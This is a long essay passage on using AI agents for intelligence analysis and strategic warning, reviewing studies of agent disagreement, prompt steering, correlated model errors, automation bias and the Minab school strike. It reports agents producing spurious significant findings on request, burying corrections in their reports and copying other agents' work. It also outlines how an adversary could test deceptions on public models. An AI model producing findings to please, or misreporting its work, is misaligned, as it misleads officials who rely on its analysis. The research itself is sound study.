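Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 agents the same records of trading in a large American share fund from 2015 to 2024. Each agent worked alone and answered six questions about how the market had changed. When asked whether daily trading volume had changed, 90 agents found that it had risen by about 6 per cent a year, and 60 found that it had fallen by almost 5 per cent a year.

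The 90 agents had measured volume in dollars and the 60 in shares, and neither group had made a mistake. The fund's share price roughly doubled over the decade, so dollar volume rose even though fewer shares were traded. Within each group the agents agreed almost exactly, and the choice between dollars and shares accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in their answers.

The agents ran on two versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Of the 100 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50 answered "up" and 50 answered "down". An official who had asked that model once would have had a roughly even chance of getting either answer, and might not have noticed that the answer depended on the meaning of "volume".

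The same could easily happen in warning. Suppose a neighbour used to send 50 military trains a week towards the border, each carrying 600 tonnes, and now sends 40 trains carrying 1,000 tonnes each. An agent that counts trains will report that military rail traffic has fallen by 20 per cent, while one that adds up the cargo will report a rise of 33 per cent, from 30,000 tonnes to 40,000.

A more precise question can remove this kind of disagreement. Gao and Xiao also asked about the quoted spread, which they defined as the gap between the best buying and selling prices. All 150 agents found that it had narrowed, at a median rate of about 6.2 per cent a year. Officials can ask for tonnes instead of "traffic", but they can't define every question this precisely. Two careful analysts may mean different things by "preparing an attack". American officers discovered this problem when they spent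 90 minutes on "unambiguous warning".

Models can also disagree when they have the same detailed instructions. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models use the same guide to score work tasks for their exposure to AI. Agreement was as low as 57 per cent. When the researchers used the scores in a calculation about counties, the result changed from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one, depending on which model did the scoring. Warning software does similar work when it sorts thousands of messages into routine and unusual before anyone counts them, so a change of model could look like a change in the neighbour's behaviour.

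### Steering an analyst with a prompt

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, tested how much the wording of a request can change the answer. They ran 4,946 analyses of three datasets with four language models. One task was to judge whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Of 29 teams of human researchers who had earlier analyzed the same data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

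A separate AI auditor read the full record of each analysis and passed 3,303 of them, or 67 per cent. Analyses that passed still reached opposite conclusions, even though the researchers had specified exactly which quantity the agents should estimate.

Each agent's prompt also expressed one of five attitudes towards the hypothesis. The sceptical prompt described the hypothesis as probably false. The most extreme prompt told the agent to maximise the evidence for it, adding "I DONT CARE HOW". The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most extreme prompt than with the sceptical one, depending on the dataset.

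These figures are weak evidence that an analyst's attitude alone can move the answer so far. When Bertran and colleagues told agents only that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, the results differed modestly. The large shifts came from ordering an agent to search for support, and few agencies would give that order so bluntly. The auditor also caught much of the resulting bad work, rejecting 57 per cent of the analyses produced under the most extreme order, compared with 23 per cent under a neutral prompt. Removing the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in results between prompts but did not close it.

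Miao and colleagues found that giving AI agents a stated belief could be enough to change the results they reported. They wrote pairs of opposing beliefs on four questions, such as whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short paragraph stating one belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. On immigration, agents with opposing beliefs tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their results was 72 per cent as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views who had analysed the same surveys.

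The software logged every step, so the researchers could see how the gap arose. Each agent tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. After the first round, the two sides had nearly identical results. The gap grew as they chose what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. In one case, two agents on opposite sides found almost the same small negative link between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated it as evidence. The other suspected that differences between countries had distorted the result, and tried another method. Both reactions are defensible, but an agent that questions only unwelcome results will drift towards its starting belief, as Heuer's analysts do when they dismiss only unwelcome reports as plants.

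Miao and colleagues also scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The two sides still disagreed in the expected directions, though the gap was about two-fifths as large as before. This shows that an agent can find support for a belief even when the data are pure noise. The scrambled data were not deceptive, however, because nobody had arranged them to support a false story.

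Newer models seem to be less swayed by a stated belief. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) repeated the immigration experiment and counted statistically significant results, which chance alone would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Miao and colleagues had also used, 59 per cent of the analyses that passed review found a significant effect in the direction of the agent's belief, compared with none for the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna.

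However, the newer models often reported false effects in response to an innocent-sounding request. Gunsilius and colleagues generated data on 2,000 imaginary people, half of whom received a treatment that had no effect. They asked four of the latest agents for "one compelling, defensible finding". Depending on the agent, between 54 and 98 per cent of the answers reported a significant effect. A single test chosen in advance would do so about 5 per cent of the time. Most of the agents usually corrected for the number of tests they had tried, but the corrected figure appeared in the opening of the report in only 7 to 25 per cent of cases.

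An official who asks every morning for the most worrying sign in the overnight traffic is making much the same request. Suppose an agent monitors 20 independent indicators, and each looks unusual on one day in 20 for innocent reasons. On a quiet day, the chance that at least one looks unusual is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The agent will therefore have something to report most mornings, and the official cannot judge its significance without knowing how many indicators the agent checked.

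### What a reviewer can see

Agencies already have supervisors check an analyst's work, but such review may not eliminate competing interpretations. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports, and agents on opposite sides of a question were about equally likely to pass. The researchers then showed 40 of the analyses to people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. A majority of reviewers passed 31 of them, though reviewers often disagreed about the same analysis.

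The reviewers saw a summary with about as much detail as a published paper. They could judge the one analysis that the agent had reported, but not the 99 it had discarded. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read everything the agent had tried, and rejected more than half of the analyses from agents told to find support. The two experiments used different tasks and prompts, so their pass rates are not directly comparable. Still, a supervisor who reads only a finished assessment cannot judge the discarded analyses either. The HypoArena tests also showed that a model may generate good explanations and then leave them out of its answer.

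Machine analysis has an advantage over human analysis because it is easier to record and repeat. Few human analysts write down every explanation they consider and reject, but software can log every step an agent takes. It can also rerun the agent from the same starting point, with no memory of the first attempt.

Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results. They rerun the agent on random parts of the data and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks impressive. If it does, they reduce the strength of the original finding accordingly. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings down to close to 5 per cent. The method needs many similar records, such as ship positions or radio intercepts.

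A few agents, rather than a crowd, may also be enough to discover how many interpretations the data allow. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, a later version of their work, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave each agent a different job. One listed the choices an analyst could make, another judged which were defensible, a third wrote a program to run the combinations, and a fourth checked the program before anyone used the results. The researchers applied this system to ten published studies, at a median cost of $56 per study. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid.

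For two of the ten studies, none of the alternative analyses gave a significant result in the published direction. Readers of those studies would have seen one confident interpretation, although the data allowed several. In such cases, machine analysis reveals existing ambiguity, which is more useful than a hundred opinions from agents that mostly make the same choices.

The system can only test the options it lists. As Gao and Xiao acknowledge, an analysis that no agent proposed "casts no vote". An agent asked whether a neighbouring country is launching an attack or holding an exercise could test thousands of combinations without ever considering that the country is putting down a coup.

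### Agreement by imitation

After Gao and Xiao's original 150 agents wrote their first reports, two AI reviewers sent each agent written criticism, and 42 per cent of the agents changed at least one of their measures. The changes had no common direction, so the agents' answers remained about as far apart as before.

The researchers then showed every agent the five reports with the highest ratings. Four of the five used the same measure of price impact, which is how much trading moves prices. Of the 60 agents that had used the main rival measure, 58 switched to the one in those four reports. On some questions, the spread of answers among agents using the same measure shrank by 80 to 99 per cent.

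The agents' behaviour on trading volume suggests that this did not happen because they recognised a better method. Two of the top reports measured volume in dollars, two measured it in shares and one counted trades. Of the 90 agents that had measured dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had measured shares switched to dollars. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Agents responding to good arguments should not have switched in both directions. The overall spread of answers on volume did not change, and on two of the six questions the spread grew, partly because agents copied the new methods inconsistently.

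The agents received no new data between the two rounds, so their near-unanimity on price impact deserved little more confidence than the earlier split between 84 agents on one measure and 66 on others. Gao and Xiao compare their result with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. A more ordinary explanation may be that an agent shown the best reports and invited to revise its own might reasonably infer that its user wants something similar. A different instruction might have reduced the copying, and Gao and Xiao accept that a better-designed system could.

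Agents may also copy one another without anyone showing them a report. In trial runs, some agents found and copied other agents' work before the researchers sealed off each agent's workspace. An intelligence agency that believes it has a hundred independent assessments should check that the agents could not read each other's files.

### Fewer methods than people use

Even AI agents that never see one another's work may resemble each other more than human analysts do. In *AI “Errors”*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) compared how 158 runs of the language model GPT-5.2 and 164 human research teams answered the same six questions about trading in European share futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price later).

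The model used a narrower range of methods than the human teams. It mostly measured change over time by fitting a straight line to the data, while the human teams divided more evenly among several approaches. Many of the human teams also removed extreme values or left out the opening and closing minutes of trading, which the model seldom did. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents all fitted a straight-line trend too, though the wording of their instructions may have encouraged this.

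Using a narrower set of methods did not always bring the estimates closer together. Huang and colleagues compared the range of the middle half of the model's estimates with the same range for the human estimates. The model's range was smaller on three of the six questions, about the same on one and larger on two. The researchers then recalculated every estimate using a standard version of its method, to remove the effects of other details in the analysis, and found that the model's estimates were closer together than the human ones on all six questions.

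On the more complicated questions, the model's typical answer also differed from the typical human answer. Nobody knows the true values, so the comparison can't show which group was closer to them, but it does show that a tight cluster of answers can come from a shared habit. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model, which wrote its programs from a description of the data because Huang and colleagues could not share the confidential records with it. An agent with access to the records might have noticed and removed extreme values.

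Models tend to choose different measures, so an agency gets some protection by using several models. Gao and Xiao later ran 35 agents on Codex, a coding agent made by OpenAI, and 34 measured trading volume in shares. Of the 50 agents using Claude Opus 4.6, 40 measured it in dollars. An agency that used only Codex would have seen almost complete agreement that volume was falling, while one that used only Opus would have seen a large majority for a rise.

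### How many analysts are ten models worth?

Using models from different companies helps less when they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, covering 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

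Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes were also more often the same, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because people also make the same mistakes as one another when a wrong answer looks attractive. Kim and colleagues' results show that having models from different companies is poor evidence of independent judgment, but they do not show that a group of models is less independent than a group of human analysts.

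*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can reject a correct answer when models make the same errors. On questions that several models got wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent, so the vote rejected a correct answer on about 14 per cent of questions.

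Part of that loss may have come from weaker models outvoting better ones. But if 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions, so shared errors must have removed much of the benefit of voting.

A standard formula gives the effective number of analysts, meaning how many independent analysts a group with correlated errors is worth:

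effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of analysts and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. A correlation of 0 means that one analyst's error does not help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that their errors are always identical.

The formula comes from averaging the analysts' estimates. Suppose the error in each estimate has variance v, a measure of how widely the errors scatter. If the errors are independent, the average of N estimates has variance v / N. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the errors only partly cancel, and the variance is v × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N. The effective number is the number of independent analysts whose average would have the same variance.

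Ten analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent analysts. Adding more analysts hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.68, or about 1.5.

| Correlation of errors | 10 analysts are worth | 100 analysts are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
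| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten analysts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 are more useful than a hundred whose errors have a correlation of 0.3. An agency would often do better to find a few analysts who err for different reasons than to run more copies of the same model.

Ignoring the correlation between models' errors can make weak evidence look nearly conclusive. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10 per cent, and ten models each report signs of one. A single report has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise the chance to 25 per cent. If the models' errors were independent, ten such reports would multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and an attack would look practically certain. With normally distributed errors and a correlation of 0.68, the reports multiply the odds by only 3¹·⁴, or about 4.7, which raises the chance of an attack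 to about 34 per cent.

The formula assumes that all the analysts are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. It applies to averages of numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes. Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent figure does not give ρ directly, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong and leaves out those that only one got wrong. An agency would have to measure the correlation on its own past questions, using cases where the truth later came out, and strategic warning has few such cases.

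### How a deceiver could exploit disagreement and agreement

Disagreement among machines would help a deceiver who wants to keep several conclusions plausible. The neighbour with the military trains could, without forging anything, send fewer trains and load them more heavily, so that the agents contradicted one another even though each reported the truth. If officials then waited for the machines to agree, the neighbour would gain time.

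Agreement among the agents would help a deceiver who wants the target to be sure of the wrong answer. If the neighbour learned that nearly all the agents counted trains, it would only have to keep the number of trains down. A hundred agents would report falling traffic, and officials might take their agreement as confirmation. The neighbour would find it easier to learn what the agents counted if the agency used a model that anyone could try.

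Shared errors could also weaken one of the finder's main protections, which is that someone designing a decoy or a false report seldom knows which model the other side uses. If models tend to make the same mistakes, the deceiver could test a deception on several public models and keep whatever fooled them all. This remains a conjecture, because Kim and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions and ratings of job applicants, and a military model trained on secret images might fail in different ways.

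If agents imitate one another, a single successful deception could mislead more of them. A sensor network can still recover the truth when an adversary controls 20 per cent of it, provided the other sensors keep reporting what they observe, but agents that copy one another may not keep doing so. Suppose a planted article misleads 20 out of 100 agents, and their reports are unusually clear because the article's account is so tidy. If the agency shows five reports to every agent and four of them come from the misled agents, most of the other 80 might adopt the false conclusion, much as 58 of 60 adopted the popular measure of price impact. Agents might, however, be less willing to accept a false account of the world than to copy a statistical method.

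The choice of which reports to show could make this worse. Kim and colleagues found that when one model grades others, it tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks their answers correct when it has made the same mistake. An AI judge misled by the planted article might therefore give the highest ratings to reports that contain the same error.

A deceiver would find it harder to steer agents through their instructions, because the agency writes them. But a deceiver can influence what officials believe, and officials decide what to ask. A leader who shared Stalin's suspicion of British warnings could ask a hundred agents for the best evidence of a British plot and receive a hundred well-argued reports. Claude Sonnet 5.5's resistance to a stated belief would help little, because the leader would be asking for a finding, and the newest agents usually supplied one even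 when the data contained nothing to find.

Prompts can also steer how models judge possible lies. In Markowitz and Levine's experiment, where the models had only the statements to judge from, changing the theory of deception in the prompt changed their verdicts far more than it changed their accuracy.

Deception could also make a group of analysts less independent than past performance suggests. Suppose ten models had an error correlation of 0.1 on ordinary questions, making them equivalent to 5.3 independent analysts. If an adversary then planted one convincing report that all ten read, their errors on that question would have the same cause, and the ten might be worth little more than one. An agency that had measured the correlation in quiet years would overestimate the group's reliability during a deception, when that reliability was lowest. Human analysts who read the same report would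 have the same problem, but an agency is less likely to overestimate the independence of ten people in one office.

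## What should be done when the evidence stays ambiguous?

If ten analysts have all read the same planted report, neither a vote nor more analysis will show whether it is true. The government still has to decide what to do, and waiting is also a decision. How sure it needs to be depends on the step it is considering.

### How sure does a government need to be?

Let p be the probability of an attack. C_false is the cost of acting when no attack is coming. C_miss is the cost of failing to act when one is coming, meaning the damage that acting would have prevented, less what acting would have cost. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and waiting costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore the better choice when

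p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

As an example with invented figures, suppose an air force fears an attack by the neighbouring state. It could disperse its aircraft from one large base to several small ones so that a single raid cannot destroy them all. If it disperses them and no attack comes, it loses 1 unit in wasted fuel and training time. If an attack catches the aircraft at the large base, it loses 99 units. The threshold for dispersal is an attack probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent.

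The air force could also bomb the neighbour's airfields first. If the neighbour was only holding an exercise, the government has started a war by mistake, a loss of 900 units. If an attack was coming, failing to strike first means a loss of 100. The probability of attack needed to justify striking first is therefore 900 / (900 + 100), or 90 per cent.

| Step | Cost if no attack is coming | Cost of not taking it if one is | Probability of attack needed |
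|---|---|---|---|
| Disperse aircraft | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Call up reservists | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Bomb the airfields first | 900 | 100 | 90% |

If there is an estimated 10 per cent chance that the alarm is real, dispersing the aircraft has an expected loss of 0.9 units, compared with 9.9 for leaving them where they are. Bombing has an expected loss of 810, compared with 10 for holding back. The same estimate therefore justifies dispersal and rules out bombing, mainly because a bombing raid, unlike dispersal, cannot be undone if the alarm turns out to be false.

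The rule also shows when a disagreement between analysts matters. If some put the chance of attack at 3 per cent and others at 40, both figures justify dispersal and neither justifies bombing. Only the decision on the call-up depends on who is right, so further work would be useful there.

A low threshold for action makes deception harder. When the neighbour falsely announced that its reservists were going home, the estimate fell from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which is still high enough to justify dispersal. To bring the estimate below the threshold, the neighbour would have to do something like actually send them home, which lowered it to about 0.6 per cent.

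In practice, the losses are harder to estimate than the probability of attack. The neighbour may see the aircraft move and conclude that it is about to be attacked, and the government can't undo that reaction by recalling them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that this starts a war with a loss of 900 units, the expected loss from a mistaken dispersal rises from 1 unit to 10, and the threshold for dispersing rises from 1 per cent to about 9. At a 2 per cent chance of war, the threshold is 16 per cent, so an estimated 10 per cent chance of attack no longer justifies dispersal.

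These figures also leave out the effects of repeating a precaution. They imply that an air force could disperse needlessly for 98 exercises and still be better off than if it had never dispersed, as long as the next one was a real attack. But crews get tired and aircraft wear out, and officials who have ordered the same precaution many times may stop ordering it, as Israel's experience in 1973 suggests.

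### Reporting a suspended judgment

A single percentage doesn't show why analysts are unsure. An estimate of ten per cent might mean that good evidence makes an attack unlikely, or that the analysts cannot tell which of several explanations is right. Pareschi (2026) proposes in *Analytic Abduction* that software should report the second situation as a result in its own right.

Under this proposal, the software accepts an explanation only if its score reaches a threshold and exceeds the score of every incompatible explanation by a set margin. Officials set the threshold and margin higher when a wrong conclusion would do more harm. If no explanation qualifies, the software reports that it has suspended judgment and lists the explanations it has not ruled out, why it has accepted none of them, and what evidence would decide between them.

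Pareschi demonstrates this on an invented computer intrusion. The intruder got in through a supplier's software update, did nothing for about 90 days, stole login details, and copied data out during routine backups. The leading explanation, skilled criminals, scored 0.83. A patient foreign intelligence service scored 0.81, and a foreign state imitating criminals scored 0.80. All three passed the threshold of 0.75, but the leader was 0.02 ahead, short of the required 0.10. The software therefore selected none of them and listed two kinds of evidence to seek, which were whether the intruder was making money from the access and whether there were other signs of imitation.

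These scores are easy to misread. A language model proposes the explanations, and a program measures how closely the wording of each one matches the wording of the evidence. It then adjusts that fit for how well the parts of the explanation support one another:

score = fit × (1 + 0.3 × coherence) / 1.3

For the criminals, the fit is 0.967 and the coherence 0.396, which gives a score of 0.83. The three scores add up to more than 2.4, so this is not an 83 per cent chance, and a government cannot compare it with C_false / (C_false + C_miss). Pareschi also assumed the 0.3 instead of estimating it from real cases, and acknowledges that the examples do not show whether the settings suit any particular field.

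The form of the report is more useful than the scores. In another invented example, health officials have three explanations for an outbreak of respiratory illness, all of which involve infection at work. Pareschi suggests improving ventilation and sick leave immediately, because both make sense under all three explanations, and delaying measures that suit only one, such as changes to commuter transport.

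Warning analysts could do something similar with the threshold rule. They might report that an exercise and a disguised attack both remain plausible, that even the lowest estimate of the chance of attack justifies dispersing aircraft, and that even the highest does not justify bombing. The call-up would depend on whether the reservists have really left, which a satellite might show the next day. This improves in one respect on Pareschi's version, which sets a single threshold for accepting an explanation, because a government needs a different threshold for each step it might take.

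Pareschi concedes that a suspended judgment, like any list of hypotheses, can leave out the true one. Pareschi also concedes that managers in a hurry can override the suspension, though they would leave a record of it.

### What a deceiver gains from delay

Pareschi describes three ways an adversary could manipulate such a system. In mimicry, the adversary copies another actor's known habits so that the defender blames the wrong party. In obfuscation, it arranges the evidence so that no explanation stands out and the defender keeps suspending judgment. In misdirection, it finds a wrong explanation the defender is already inclined to accept and supplies evidence until that explanation passes every test.

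Pareschi thinks misdirection has the most serious consequences, because the defender acts with confidence on a conclusion the adversary built, as German commanders did when they kept forces near Calais. With a high threshold and a wide margin, the adversary must supply more false evidence, but Pareschi accepts that no method can fully protect against an opponent who has studied it.

Obfuscation is the bigger problem for warning, because an attacker may need only a few days of hesitation. It is the machine-age form of ambiguity-increasing deception, and a system designed to suspend judgment seems to give attackers a reason to use it. This is a strong objection to such a system, and the table shows how attackers could exploit its hesitation.

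Suppose the estimated probability of an attack is 30 per cent, above the 20 per cent needed to call up reservists. Calling them up now has an expected loss of 0.7 × 20 = 14 units. But analysts expect tomorrow's reconnaissance flight to show whether an attack is coming, and if one is, it has only a 10 per cent chance of coming before then. Waiting a day has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.1 × 80 = 2.4 units, so waiting is sensible.

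The neighbour then makes sure that the flight shows nothing conclusive. Analysts hope the next flight will, and the same calculation favours waiting again. Over nine such days, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (1 − 0.9⁹) × 80, or about 14.7 units, which is more than calling up the reservists on the first day would have cost. Each delay would have been reasonable if the next flight were going to settle the matter, but the neighbour was preventing that.

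A government can limit the harm from prolonged uncertainty by deciding in advance how long it will wait and what it will do if the evidence is still ambiguous. It should keep the deadline secret, since an attacker who knew it could strike just before. Modest precautions, such as dispersing aircraft, also help because they reduce the damage a surprise attack would do. Each further day of uncertainty is then less dangerous for the defender and less useful to the attacker.

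### Four checks and how long they take

Agencies can also try to reduce the ambiguity. There is little published work on how long the usual checks take, so some of the times below are rough judgments.

Assessing each sensor separately is the quickest option. It lets an officer see whether one source or several support an alarm, which a single combined assessment can hide. In missile warning, this approach is called dual phenomenology, and it adds the several minutes between the satellite's detection and the radar's. For slower questions, such as whether troops are massing, the data usually exist already, and the extra time is mostly spent reading two or three assessments instead of one. The check fails if a decoy matches the real target on everything the sensors measure.

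Repeating an analysis with different models takes longer. One full analysis took Miao and colleagues' agents about 15 minutes, and an agency with enough computers could run a hundred at once. Reading the results would then take the most time, since one person spending five minutes on each report would need more than eight hours. A program could group the reports by conclusion, but it might drop an explanation that appears in only one of them. Disagreement between the runs would be more informative than agreement, because models tend to share errors.

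In an adversarial review, the reviewer tries to show that a conclusion is wrong. They might assume that the main source is corrupted and check what evidence remains, or work out what a deceiver would have had to do and look for traces of it. Such a review would probably take hours for a single report and days for a major estimate, because the reviewer must return to the original sources. Ellison (2026), in *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, gives a reason to start with the results that nobody has questioned. People examine an AI's output less carefully when it matches their expectations, although it may still be a fluke, an error of method or a deliberate falsehood. Ellison offers no data, but the claim fits past deceptions that confirmed what analysts already believed.

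The reviewer should also record their own assessment before seeing the machine's output. Pareschi warns that in a group of people and programs, the first member to reach a confident conclusion tends to sway the rest, and language models are fast and fluent.

Human reporting from the ground is usually the slowest check. In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) expects AI agents to fill the internet with false articles, accounts and satellite images, and argues that the American military should rely more on people who can see events for themselves. Soldiers in the field now mostly collect data for others to interpret. Krohley wants them to work alongside academics and write structured analyses that feed directly into the military's AI systems.

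Krohley goes too far in calling human observation "the only reliable way" to cut through the noise. An honest observer can mistake a decoy for a launcher, and human sources can work for the other side, as Germany's spies in Britain did. The stronger argument is that people make different mistakes from satellites and software, and can look inside a truck. A suitable person who is already in place and can communicate safely might report within hours, but recruiting one in a closed country can take years, so an agency has to start long before the crisis. Krohley's plan also depends on the presence of American troops, who are seldom inside the country that might attack.

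For an incoming missile, only the separate sensor assessments clearly fit into the half hour available. A 15-minute run would take half of that time. A government that has weeks can do all four checks, provided that someone decides beforehand when to stop.

### Does human review catch the machine's mistakes?

Most of these checks end with a person deciding whether to accept a machine's output. That person may rely too much on the machine, which researchers call automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which they call algorithm aversion.

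*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and part of each aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI or a human analyst, whether it was fully trained or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

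After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and experience and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they are not error rates because they count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right.

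A newer experiment separates good advice from bad. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026, *What is Human in Judgment?*) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had been to university. The main results come from the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's answer.

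After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 per cent of rounds with wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described it as fully trained, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in training.

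Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of all the rounds they counted. The number of rounds suggests that this figure includes people whose first answer was already right. The cadets had 516 of these rounds, and the advice was right in about half of them, or 258. If their first answers were wrong 23 per cent of the time, as they were during practice, they had about 59 mistakes to correct in those 258 rounds. They switched to the right answer about 29 times, so on this rough estimate, good advice may have corrected about half of these mistakes.

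These results somewhat support the hope that trained people can correct a machine, but the test conditions were favourable. The cadets could compare a picture with a guide, while an analyst reading a summary of a thousand intercepted messages may have nothing similar to check it against. Nobody tested whether people notice an attack when the machine raises no alarm, and a missed attack is the error that matters most in a surprise. The cadets were also volunteers and not yet officers, and the earlier survey dates from 2022, when fewer people had used AI.

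Deception makes review harder still. The cadets were sensible to trust a well-tested adviser more, but ordinary tests do not show how a system behaves when an adversary has arranged its data. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An adversary who left a system alone for years and then deceived it once would benefit from this tendency.

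Distrusting machines does not solve the problem. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A reviewer helps when they have separate evidence and time to examine it, but otherwise they can only guess when to overrule the machine.

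### The school in Minab

American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports 150 to 175 dead, at least 123 of them children. There is no known deception in the case, but the reported causes, old information and too much reliance on software, would also have left the military vulnerable to it.

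*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record. *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (Dnevni avaz, 2026), a Bosnian report from July, alleges that senior commanders received database warnings that the intelligence was out of date and knowingly ignored them.

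International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review. The review reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's AI system all contributed to the strike. The headline mentions only the AI system, so it overstates the reported findings. The article credits a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the review. Other articles from the same week may rely on the same officials, so they may not be independent evidence.

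Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in saying so, but nothing made public disproves it. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

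The public still does not know whether the software proposed the school as a target, ranked it among others, or only displayed a record that people had failed to update. Planners working without AI from the same record might have made the same mistake. AI could have contributed less directly, by letting the military strike faster than its staff could check. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Maven helped the United States and Israel strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every minute and a half. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. The average does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, since planners could have prepared many targets before the war.

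The threshold rule suggests requiring very strong evidence for such a strike, because a missile strike is irreversible and hitting a school by mistake would do enormous harm. Waiting for a new satellite picture would also usually lose little, since a building cannot move, though commanders on the first day of a war might not want to give up surprise. A record that nobody has recently checked should therefore seldom be enough.

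The Pentagon opened its investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July. The Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. What should change depends on those findings. If officers saw a warning and ignored it, a better model would not have helped. If the software presented an old record as current, more careful officers might still have approved the strike.

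## Does better deception make nuclear war more or less likely?

Nuclear-armed states keep many of their missiles on trucks and submarines, which can move before an attacker strikes. If AI makes these missiles easier to find, a first strike may become more tempting. Using AI to hide them better reduces that temptation, but it may also make it harder for rivals to tell what each other is doing.

### Why exposed missiles could tempt an attacker

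The United States, Britain, France, Russia and China all hide missiles in submarines. Russia and China also put them on mobile launchers, which can shelter in places such as Russia's northern forests. An attacker that cannot find these weapons has to expect retaliation.

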